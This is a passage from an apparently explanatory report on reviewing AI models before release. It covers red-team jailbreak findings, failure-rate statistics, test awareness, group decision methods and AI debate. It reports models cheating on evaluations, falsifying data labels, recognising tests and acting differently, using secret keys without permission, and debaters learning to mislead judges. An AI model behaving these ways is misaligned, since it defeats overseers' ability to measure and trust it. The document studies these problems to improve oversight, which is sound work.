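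The version tested matters as much as the time. Apollo tested a nearly final Astra, so its results probably apply to the released model. Sometimes testers use a version that the public will never get. The UK AI Security Institute switched off the developers' cyber filters and left internet access on to find out what the models could do for skilled users, according to its 2026 account of a security incident during its own testing. Such a test can reveal a dangerous ability, but not whether the public version would let anyone use it. To find that out, testers need the safeguards exactly as they will run at launch.

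### The UK institute's test of GPT-5.5

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, the UK institute tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using the model for cyberattacks. The institute's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent.

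OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. The institute tried to check the result but couldn't, because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI launched the model without that check.

Outside red teams had also attacked the cyber safeguards. The final version blocked every serious jailbreak that they had found and OpenAI had verified, so the repairs worked against those known attacks. But these results don't show how long an expert would have needed to find a new one. The institute had just answered that question for the old version, so it was the natural team to answer it for the new one.

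It isn't clear how long it would have taken to supply a corrected version and for the UK AI Security Institute to test it. If a few days would have been enough, waiting looks like the better choice, because a developer needs much less reason for a short delay than for a cancellation, and there was a fair chance that another quick attack existed. The institute had found weaknesses in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. However, OpenAI also watched for misuse and could suspend accounts, so an attacker would not have had unlimited time after a successful jailbreak.

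The people who decided on the release probably knew all this. The Safety Advisory Group drew on an internal version of OpenAI's report on its cyber safeguards and found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. The public learned of the jailbreak on release day, from OpenAI's summary. The institute's report on the model's hacking abilities followed a week later, on 30 April, going by the date Willison (2026) linked to it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* confirms that the institute also described the jailbreak and its own failed attempt to check the repair.

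The gap was longer with Astra. OpenAI's system card summarised the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, and the institute published its own account on 28 September, 25 days after the release. In both cases, customers deciding on the first day whether to use the model had only the developer's description of what the outside testers had found. OpenAI reported bad news candidly, but another developer might not.

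Who writes the summary also matters inside the company. Red teams that attack computer networks normally agree on the scope and rules with their host before they start, but critics cited in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) complain that AI red teams often lack clear procedures for reporting what they find. An easy improvement would be for outside testers to send their report directly to the people who decide on the release, as well as to the team that built the safeguards.

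### What no failures in 300 trials means

Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts and the model never fails. A model that fails once in a hundred independent attempts would get this clean result about 5% of the time, by the same calculation used for the invoice test. Statisticians therefore call 1% the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. For a large number of attempts with no failures, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

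A rate of 1% sounds low until many people use the model:

| Trials with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at the limit, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The last column shows a worst case, and the test results are also consistent with a far lower failure rate, or even zero. The column also assumes that each use resembles a trial. If the 300 trials were all attacks, and only one use in a thousand is an attack, the limit is 10 failures a day instead of 10,000. Ten failures a day would hardly matter if they were rude answers, but would be a disaster if they gave people working instructions for a weapon.

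Random testing is impractical for rare and severe harms. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, a developer would need three million trials without a failure, and experts would have to judge many of the answers. Red teams therefore search for failures instead of sampling ordinary use, but the formula behind the three million figure doesn't apply to the results of such a search.

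### Why the trials are not independent

If the 300 invoices with hidden instructions use only ten different tricks, and the agent either resists a trick every time or falls for it every time, the engineer has effectively run 10 trials. The upper limit is then 26% instead of 1%, and it applies to the share of tricks that work, not the share of invoices. Even the 26% limit assumes that one engineer's ideas are a random sample of criminals' tricks.

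Real attackers also try again. If a model failed 1% of the time, which 300 clean trials can't rule out, an attacker with 300 tries would succeed at least once 95% of the time. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found, using developers' own figures, that attackers who hid instructions in material the model reads still succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time, so a test that allowed one try would make the model look much safer. Skilled attackers do better than independent tries suggest because they learn from each refusal. OpenAI now allows for some of this by letting automated attackers adjust over several turns and counting the model as successful only if it resists every attempt.

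Attackers also share what works, so a universal jailbreak that took one person weeks to find can be used by others within minutes. The success rate among attackers could rise from near zero to near 100% in a day, with no change to the model. The time or money needed to find the first jailbreak is therefore a better measure than a single percentage, and the UK institute and FAR.AI both report results in this form. The institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart. A developer can compare such a figure with the resources available to a hobbyist, a criminal group or a government.

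### When the model recognises the test

Trials are also unrepresentative when the model recognises them as tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that this has become more common and has made reliable testing before release harder.

Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41% of runs at the second-highest reasoning setting that Apollo tried, and in 51% at the highest. If a model recognises half of 300 tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other 150 provide evidence about its behaviour in ordinary use. With no failures, the upper limit on its failure rate in ordinary use then doubles from 1% to 2%. If the model recognises every test, a clean result provides no evidence about ordinary use, however many trials there are.

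Testers can only count a model's awareness of being tested when the model writes it down. Apollo found that an earlier model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the model might be less aware or might only be less open about it. The second explanation would be worse than no change, because testers would trust the results more while having less reason to.

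Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In the UK institute's simulations, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, sometimes because it had spotted mistakes in them. If it attacked outside targets only when it had correctly worked out that they didn't exist, the 12% figure overstates the danger. The institute said it didn't yet know whether this was the case. It had good reason not to dismiss the result, because in earlier security incidents other companies' models had exceeded their permitted limits after wrongly concluding that part of their surroundings was simulated.

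Some models also interfere with the measurement by cheating. Every frontier model that the UK institute tested for cheating did so, according to TNW's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute said that none had yet got past its manual review undetected, but reviewers would not know about any cheating they missed. METR, another independent evaluator, detected so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that it did not consider its own measurement of the model's abilities robust. So readers have to be careful with high scores as well as clean results.

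Small changes to a test can affect the result even if the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. In one of Apollo's experiments, Astra labelled data for a simulated research project and falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs (0.17%). When the instructions explained the harm that false labels would do, it falsified none in 20,000 runs. If Apollo had run only the second version, the formula would have given an upper limit of 0.015%, about one-eleventh of the rate in ordinary runs. That limit would have been correct for the instructions tested, but few real users would write such instructions.

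Replaying real tasks can bring a test closer to real use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models, had Astra continue each one in a simulated workspace, and used an AI monitor to look for misbehaviour. The monitor flagged no action as part of a broader harmful plan, but it flagged 34 actions, or 0.063%, that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as using a secret key without permission. The monitor flagged 73 such actions for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, a million such tasks a day would produce about 630 objectionable actions.

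Astra showed awareness of being tested in about 10% of the replayed tasks, far less than in Apollo's tests, which makes the replay a more believable picture of ordinary work. But OpenAI's employees were not trying to misuse the model, so the replay provides little evidence about attackers. A review needs replayed tasks to estimate how often ordinary use goes wrong, and a red team to find out how much effort it takes to deliberately make the model fail.

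### What finding would stop the launch

The GPT-5.5 system card reports that experts took six hours to find a jailbreak, but it gives no minimum time that would have been acceptable for release. Without that threshold, the result can be used to argue for launching, because finding the jailbreak took expertise, or against it, because the experts needed less than a working day.

Developers' safety frameworks specify in advance which abilities call for stronger safeguards, and this has changed what developers do. In 2025, several released new models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anyone relying on clean test results should want developers to respond to unclear ones this way. OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that a model like Astra must pass before staff can use it internally.

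The standards for safeguards are vaguer. OpenAI launched Astra even though it had found that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It promised not to accept further decline in monitorability "beyond a limit" without new evidence of good behaviour, but did not publish the limit.

A developer could set the rule before the red team starts. The hours in this example are invented:

| What the red team reports | What the developer does |
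|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak found in under 40 hours of expert work | Holds the launch, repairs the safeguards and has the same team look for new attacks on the final version |
| A universal jailbreak that took longer | Launches, with the most dangerous abilities limited to verified customers |
| No universal jailbreak after 200 hours on the final version | Launches as planned |
| Fewer hours than agreed, or the wrong version | Treats the test as not done |

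The first rule would have delayed GPT-5.5's release for a repair, and the last would have extended the delay until the institute had a working copy of the final version.

A simpler rule, that the red team must find nothing, would block every launch because the institute has found weaknesses in every system it tested. Executives would soon start granting exceptions. OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model of this type and aims to make them hard to find. The right number of hours depends on whom the safeguards are meant to stop. Forty hours might discourage someone acting on impulse, but it wouldn't stop a government agency. A higher threshold would hold back more models whose other protections were good enough.

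Outsiders may disagree with a developer about which weaknesses are acceptable. AI Frontiers reports that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 a few days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak that worked only on a narrow range of cyber tasks. Anthropic's reviewers could have missed it despite being thorough, or they could have known of similar weaknesses and judged them tolerable.

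## Arranging disagreement through devil's advocates, dissenters and debate

Even when a red team does its work well, the people who read its report can agree too quickly about what it means. Psychologists and management researchers have tried several ways to make a group argue before it decides. To illustrate these methods, suppose a developer has built a model that finds software flaws, and the launch team wants to offer it to every customer next week.

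### Three ways to run the meeting

To use a devil's advocate, the chief executive picks a manager days in advance to argue against release, whatever the manager believes. The launch team presents its plan and the advocate attacks it, for example by asking why 200 hours without a jailbreak should reassure anyone when attackers will have months. The team responds or changes the plan, and the advocate attacks the new version.

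Dialectical inquiry takes more preparation. One group writes down the assumptions behind the launch plan, such as that the safeguards will hold for at least six months. A second group assumes the opposite and develops the best plan for that case, perhaps giving the model only to 40 organisations that maintain important software. Both groups present their plans, and everyone at the meeting debates which assumptions are true. The final decision may combine parts of both plans.

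In a debate before a judge, one side argues that the model is safe enough for general release and the other argues that it isn't. Each side submits a short written case without seeing the other's, and then a reply. The chief executive acts as judge, staying out of the argument, reading both sides and deciding. This saves time because the debaters don't have to agree, but each side is trying to persuade the judge and may do so with a bad argument.

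If a devil's advocate wins the argument, the chief executive still has to improvise an alternative, whereas dialectical inquiry requires a complete second plan. That could have helped with the GPT-4o update, when OpenAI seems to have overlooked the option of a short delay. The management researcher Cosier called this requirement the fundamental difference between the two techniques, but suggested that groups might get the same benefits without it.

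### Comparisons with ordinary discussion

*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) compared the three approaches in groups of fast-rising middle managers who worked on strategic planning. Groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy made significantly better decisions than the consensus groups, and the two techniques did equally well. Their members also reported reconsidering their own assumptions more. With practice, groups made better decisions and took less time.

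However, managers who had argued were less willing to accept what their group decided. This could matter after a limited launch, which works only if the sales staff turn away customers who don't qualify. Staff who think the limits are a mistake may start granting exceptions. Seeking consensus instead wouldn't help the developer if it led to a worse decision.

Researchers have argued for decades about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, pointed out that much of the early research used one kind of laboratory task, in which people learn to make predictions from several cues, and that this may have biased the results. Schwenk (1989), in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, tried to settle the dispute by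 combining the studies statistically, but reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies, so the answer depended partly on how the reviewer combined the results. Researchers disagreed less about whether the techniques help at all, and later researchers cite a second review by Schwenk (1990) as evidence that both improve group decisions.

Experiments comparing devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry have had mixed results. In Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (1995), groups solved a case problem either face to face or through computers. Groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions and recommended a better one than groups that used dialectical inquiry or only had an expert's advice. Groups working through computers considered more solutions than face-to-face groups but needed more rounds of voting to agree. Stone,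 Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared the techniques in 25 groups and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer. By contrast, *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports that business students and experienced managers playing a business game put their companies in a better long-term position with dialectical inquiry than with devil's advocacy or consensus, and also liked it more.

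Fjermestad's *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (2019) reviewed 52 studies from fifty years and found that the experiments favour devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. Most groups in the experiments were students without a leader, while the case studies followed practising managers with one. A release meeting looks more like the case studies, but these have no comparison group, so we can't tell what the managers would have decided without the technique. A developer might as well choose on practical grounds, and use dialectical inquiry if there is a serious alternative to the launch plan and someone has time to work it out.

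"Better" in these experiments presumably means rated better, since a case problem has no recorded outcome. The experiments also typically gave every member of a group the same information, so the results may show only that arguing helps people make better use of what they already know. In a release review, the more serious problem may be that people have different information.

### Facts that only one person knows

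Psychologists study this problem with the hidden-profile task. Each member of a group gets some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. The shared facts make a worse option look best, and the group can find the best option only by putting the other facts together. Three people in a release meeting might be in this position:

| Who knows it | The fact | Why that person isn't worried |
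|---|---|---|
| Head of testing | The red team never attacked the model's new long-term memory | Believes that the feature will be off at launch |
| Product manager | The memory will be on for every customer | Believes that the red team has tested it |
| Security engineer | The misuse monitor cannot read the memory | Believes that only a few trusted customers will have it |

Everyone also knows that the model did well in the other tests and that the pilot customers liked it. If the three don't mention the memory, they will approve the launch, and every customer will get a feature that nobody has tested against attacks or can monitor.

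Groups are bad at pooling facts scattered among their members. In the original 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, 83% of groups chose the best option when everyone had all the facts, but only 18% did when the facts were scattered. Part of the reason is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each of three people has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to only one of them comes up 40% of the time, while one known to all three comes up 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). People also tend to start by comparing preferences, and once they find that they agree, they see little reason to keep exchanging facts.

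In theory, a devil's advocate or a rival plan should keep the exchange going. In *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) tested a variant of dialectical inquiry on 84 students in Munich, who worked in groups of three on four decisions, such as which flat to rent or whom to hire. In half of the groups, each member had to argue for one of the three options, whatever they thought of it. They swapped options every three minutes until everyone had argued for all three, and then had four minutes to decide. The other groups talked freely.

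The groups with assigned roles mentioned 44% of the facts that only one member knew, compared with 38% in the other groups. Their rate rose from 37% in the first task to 49% in the fourth. But they did not make significantly better decisions. Across the three tasks with a hidden profile, groups of both kinds found the best option only 7% of the time, and no group found it unless at least one member had preferred it from the start. With only 28 groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, though a 7% success rate seems to leave little room for one.

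The extra facts made so little difference because people had already decided. When a clear majority of a group preferred one option before the discussion, the group chose that option 91% of the time. In an earlier experiment, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt found that this can happen even without group pressure. They gave people misleading partial information, then a written record of an imaginary discussion that contained all the facts. Most people kept their first choice because they judged the facts that supported it to be more credible and important. Most people who read the same record with no earlier preference chose correctly.

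Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely. They also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. The researchers warned that the benefit might shrink when the misleading facts are stronger. That may explain why their result was better than that of the Munich experiment, where in 76% of the hidden-profile cases all three members began by preferring the same wrong option.

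For a release meeting, this suggests that getting people to share facts is not enough. The specialists in the example have worked on the model for months and will arrive with firm opinions. A week before the meeting, a developer could have each of them send in what they know about the launch and what they are assuming. Someone who has not yet formed a view could then read all the submissions, and would have a fair chance of noticing that the three beliefs about the memory contradict each other.

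### Dissenters who mean it

Groups do better when their members really disagree. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had groups of three students choose a pilot for an airline. The best of the four candidates had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student's sheet listed only some of these points, with three good and three bad for the best candidate and four good and two bad for each of the others. The researchers asked the students which candidate they preferred, then formed groups with different mixes of opinion.

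| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| All three had the full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. In one group that agreed, members compared their preferences, found that they matched and stopped without mentioning any facts.

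The success rates in the middle two rows, 26% and 62%, need careful interpretation. The 26% is close to the 25% that picking at random among four candidates would achieve, but these groups weren't guessing. If they had merely bargained over their first choices, none would have succeeded, so the disagreement must have led some of them to reconsider a candidate nobody had wanted. The 62% is harder to interpret because the researchers could not randomly assign who preferred the right candidate. Students who saw through the misleading facts may also have been better at arguing.

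Two other lines of research directly compare real dissent with assigned dissent. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) tested whether 201 employees and managers, in groups of three, would look for further information on both sides or mainly for information supporting the option they already favoured. Real disagreement within a group did more than a devil's advocate to prevent a one-sided search, apparently because it made people less confident.

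The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared the effects of a sincere dissenter and a devil's advocate who made the same arguments. In the experiment, which Nemeth describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions*, people who all favoured low compensation for an injured person discussed the amount by computer. They read messages that appeared to come from others in their group, but the researchers had written them in advance. In some groups, one supposed member argued for a high sum and seemed sincere. In others, the same arguments came from someone whom the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate. People who faced the sincere dissenter then listed thoughts on both sides of the question. Those who faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of their own position, as if the exercise had helped them persuade themselves.

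In the second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) asked people for solutions to a management problem after a similar discussion. This time they compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to believe the argument, one known to disbelieve it, and one who gave no sign either way. Only the authentic dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions, and it made no difference whether a devil's advocate believed the argument.

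It makes sense to take a sincere objection more seriously than a devil's advocate's. A colleague who is free to keep quiet probably objects more often when something is wrong, so the objection is evidence of a flaw even before anyone considers the reasons, as the testers' unease was in the GPT-4o example. A devil's advocate objects to every launch, so you can't learn anything about the model from the mere fact that they objected. But this can't fully explain Nemeth's results, because a devil's advocate who is known to believe the argument reveals just as much as a sincere dissenter, yet had no more effect than other devil's advocates. Nemeth suggests that a role-player shows no courage, and that people engage less with someone whose mind they can't change.

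These experiments measured thoughts and solutions, not whether anyone became more accurate. They also made the devil's advocate weaker than a good one would be, because the advocate had to follow scripted arguments and could not discover anything. In a real review, a manager who spent a week looking for reasons to stop the launch might find that nobody had tested the memory. Colleagues would have to respond to that fact whether or not the manager believed the rest of the argument. This difference may be why devil's advocates did well in the management experiments and badly in Nemeth's.

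### When nobody dissents

One objection to Nemeth is that a developer can't produce authentic dissent on demand. Greitemeyer and colleagues point out that an organisation can build a group around real disagreement only if it can choose the members and knows their opinions beforehand. Neither is usually possible with an existing board. Everyone in a release meeting may want the launch, because people with serious doubts may have left the project long before.

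Others may hide their doubts. *Minority Influence in Organizations* summarises decades of research in which people tended to yield to the powerful and side with the majority. An employee who tries to stop a product that the chief executive wants may lose a promotion or a job, while a student who disagrees about an airline pilot risks only brief awkwardness. A devil's advocate has some protection because everybody knows that the boss asked for the criticism, but if Nemeth is right, knowing this also makes the criticism easier to ignore.

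A developer can at least find out whether it has dissenters by asking each member, before the meeting, to write down privately whether they would launch, on what terms and why. If two out of seven would not, the chief executive can invite them to explain their own view, without calling them devil's advocates. The exercise can still be useful if they turn out to be wrong. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that much of a majority's power comes from being unanimous, and that a single challenger, even a mistaken one, makes it easier for others to think for themselves.

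If everyone involved in the decision favours launching, the developer can look elsewhere for someone who disagrees. The Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, and abolished the traditional role in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had publicly called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church heard his objections and decided they were irrelevant. A developer could similarly ask a security researcher who has criticised its last launch to read the evidence under a confidentiality agreement. If it can't find such a person in time, it can still assign a devil's advocate, which the management experiments suggest is better than an easy consensus.

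### AI systems in human groups

An AI system doesn't risk its career by disagreeing, so several research teams have asked whether it could raise awkward points. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a language model argued against the majority in groups with senior and junior members. One junior participant said afterwards, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But participants saw only a subtle effect on the decisions, and one thought the group might as well save energy by deciding without the AI. The researchers also worried that too many counterarguments could overload people and make the discussion unpleasant.

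Larger experiments have measured whether groups choose correctly. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event in a hidden-profile task. Some had a human facilitator, some had the language model GPT-4o as facilitator, and others had a single reminder to share information or no help. The AI facilitator got the quietest members to take part more, and groups shared more information. Neither kind of facilitator significantly improved the final decisions, a result similar to the one in Munich nearly twenty years earlier.

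A newer experiment had more success. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had 138 groups of three strangers choose the best of three job candidates by text chat. In 92 of the groups, GPT-5 followed the conversation and stepped in when it judged this would help. It could summarise the discussion, encourage someone who had gone quiet, or play devil's advocate when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. It was not told which candidate was best. Of the groups with GPT-5, 52 (57%) chose correctly, compared with 15 of the 46 groups (33%) without it. Whether GPT-5 wrote to the whole group or privately to each member made no difference to accuracy.

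This is the best evidence so far that an AI facilitator can improve a decision, but it is weak evidence for devil's advocacy. The researchers did not test the three kinds of help separately. They also counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from getting the last member to agree, which is nearly the opposite of a devil's advocate's purpose. Groups that received private messages did not reveal significantly more of the critical facts than groups without help, yet they did as well as groups that received public messages.

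The task was also easier than the one in Munich. Each member's information favoured a different candidate, so one of the three presumably began with some reason to prefer the right one. In the airline experiment, groups with such a member succeeded far more often. An AI facilitator may therefore be most useful when a group already has a dissenter and the other members need help to listen. Nobody has yet tested the harder case of a release committee whose members all favour the launch for the same misleading reasons.

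### AI debate before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by having two of them argue opposite sides before a human or a weaker AI judge. They hoped that a judge who could not find the flaw in an argument alone would recognise it when the other side pointed it out. A chief executive choosing between the arguments of two specialists is in a similar position.

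Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, whether or not it is right. A launch team that presents its own case for release acts as a consultant. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that, in experiments in 2023 and 2024, judges were more accurate with a debate than with a consultant who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In the experiments with human consultants, many of the judges' errors occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

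By the end of 2024, studies had found that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently do better than asking the judge without a debate. Work since then has mostly tried to find out when debate helps and which judges it helps.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical subjects. People chose between two claims, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one claim each, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Among people who had a single adviser instead of a debate, it went from 51% to 49%. Comparing these changes overstates the benefit of debate, because the people who read debates started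 with lower accuracy. They finished only 9 percentage points ahead of the others, and not far above the 50% expected from guessing. More confident people were more often right. Among everyone who judged a debate alone or before a group discussion, 61% were right, compared with 75% of those who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100.

Discussing the debate afterwards did not make groups of people more accurate. They were 63% accurate before the discussion and 62% after it, while counting the votes of separate judges gave some of the best results. A chief executive who wants several people to judge a debate should therefore collect their verdicts before they discuss it.

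AI judges gained much less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%. When several copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, those in the minority often switched to the majority's answer, and did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Panels of different models did not have this problem. A developer that wants AI judges to screen arguments for a release meeting should at least avoid using a panel of copies of one model.

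### What makes a debate mislead

Some of the failures involve how the judge treats the critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had an AI model solve programming problems or logic puzzles, and a critic using the same model said whether it agreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairs of models, the judge did better with the critic than when it heard only from the model that had produced the solution. Judges in those pairs accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected correct ones about as often as they did without the critic, so they were more accurate rather than just stricter.

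In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong. The judge also did much less checking once a critic had spoken. It summarised the critic's opinion as evidence when it should have tested the claim. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the danger is easy to recognise in a meeting. An executive who notes down that "safety has raised some concerns" may feel that somebody has dealt with the matter.

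Elasky and colleagues also found that almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and that further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. One independent critique may therefore be nearly as useful as a full debate for a developer with little time. The critic in these experiments was free to agree with the solution, so it was more like an honest reviewer than a devil's advocate.

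Other problems appear when debaters learn what persuades the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the trained model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. Adding a critic, trained at the same time to convince the judge that the solution was wrong, kept the judge accurate for much longer. The solutions' peak accuracy was also slightly higher, at about 75% compared with 73%.

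But this worked only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In early trials without a limit, the critic's objections grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. A critic that always wins doesn't help the judge. The researchers settled on limits of up to 150 words, and conceded that this could stop the critic from explaining a complicated flaw. They also think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless they are restricted. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026, in which the solutions improved but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

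Employees also learn what persuades their boss. If the chief executive is impressed by thick reports, the launch team and its critics will both write them, and the side with more staff will win. Limiting each side to two pages would help, as long as the critics can attach the evidence for anything that doesn't fit.

All of these AI experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell when a judge was wrong. A decision to release a model depends partly on facts and partly on how much risk is acceptable, and the question of acceptable risk has no correct answer. For the factual part, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) suggests that the two sides work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can check. It argues that debate by persuasion demands too much of a weak judge.

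In the release meeting, one side might say that the safeguards are strong and the other that they are weak, and the chief executive would have no way to tell who is right. If the two sides have to agree on exactly where they differ, they may find that they disagree about whether a jailbreak from last month still works on the final version, which a tester can check in an afternoon. Or they may find that they expect the same number of successful attacks and disagree only about whether that number is acceptable. More testing won't settle that, so the chief executive has to decide it openly.

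## Weighing the evidence and combining judgments

Decision-makers enter a release meeting with conflicting test scores, testers' impressions and objections, just as user ratings conflicted with expert unease before the GPT-4o update. They can work through the evidence using a fixed procedure, or each can privately estimate the chance of a serious incident and someone can combine the estimates. Intelligence agencies have taught analysts a fixed procedure for years, but in experiments, combining people's separate estimates with simple arithmetic has reduced errors more.

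### The matrix method

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, devised Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. They work row by row, rating how well the evidence fits each hypothesis from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). They remove any evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, because it can't help them choose. Then they add up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis, and the one with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely.

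For an invented model, the table might look like this:

| Evidence | Safe to release | Not safe to release |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot customers like the model | +1 | +1 |
| A red team found no universal jailbreak in 200 hours | +2 | −1 |
| Experienced testers feel uneasy about the model | −1 | +1 |
| The model misreports its own actions more often than its predecessor did | −1 | +2 |
| Total of the negative ratings | −2 | −1 |

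The first row doesn't help us decide, since customers might like the model whether or not it is safe. Based on the remaining evidence, "not safe to release" ranks as more likely.

The positive ratings are ignored, an idea that seems to come from the philosopher Karl Popper. He argued that one black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can prove it. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, object that this reasoning applies to universal claims, and that a single piece of evidence can rarely disprove a claim about a particular case. For example, a clean red-team result makes it less likely that a model is flawed but doesn't rule it out.

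Heuer's method also gives no clear rule for distinguishing "inconsistent" from "highly inconsistent". If a reviewer rates the red team's result −2 against "not safe", the two hypotheses tie. If the reviewer also rates the testers' unease as neutral, "safe" comes out ahead, so two people who agree about all the facts can reach opposite conclusions.

Reviewers could instead estimate how often they would see each finding with a sound model and with a seriously flawed one:

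| Finding | Sound models | Flawed models | Effect on the odds of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers like it | 80% | 80% | None |
| No universal jailbreak | 60% | 20% | Divides them by 3 |
| Testers are uneasy | 15% | 50% | Multiplies them by 3.3 |
| More misreporting | 20% | 60% | Multiplies them by 3 |

If one model in ten has a serious flaw, the odds of a flaw start at 1 to 9, and these findings raise the chance from 10% to about 27%. So the model is probably sound, contrary to what the matrix suggested, because the matrix leaves out the starting rate. The matrix also shows only which hypothesis is more likely, which the developer doesn't need to know. A developer that stops a release when the chance of a flaw exceeds 20% should stop this one, even though the model is probably sound.

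This calculation can mislead too, because it treats the findings as independent. If the testers were uneasy because they had noticed the misreporting, the calculation counts one problem twice. Without the testers' unease, the chance of a flaw falls back to 10%.

### Tests of the matrix

Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to learn and use analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) or to work in their own way. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, and how common each was in every tribe. Assuming the facts were independent, the correct probabilities were 46%, 31%, 15% and 8%.

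Since the man belonged to exactly one tribe, an analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%. On average they added up to 177% with ACH and 154% without it. The average error was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the experiment is better evidence that ACH didn't help than that it did harm. The ACH group was much better at judging which facts were useful, but this didn't make its probabilities more accurate.

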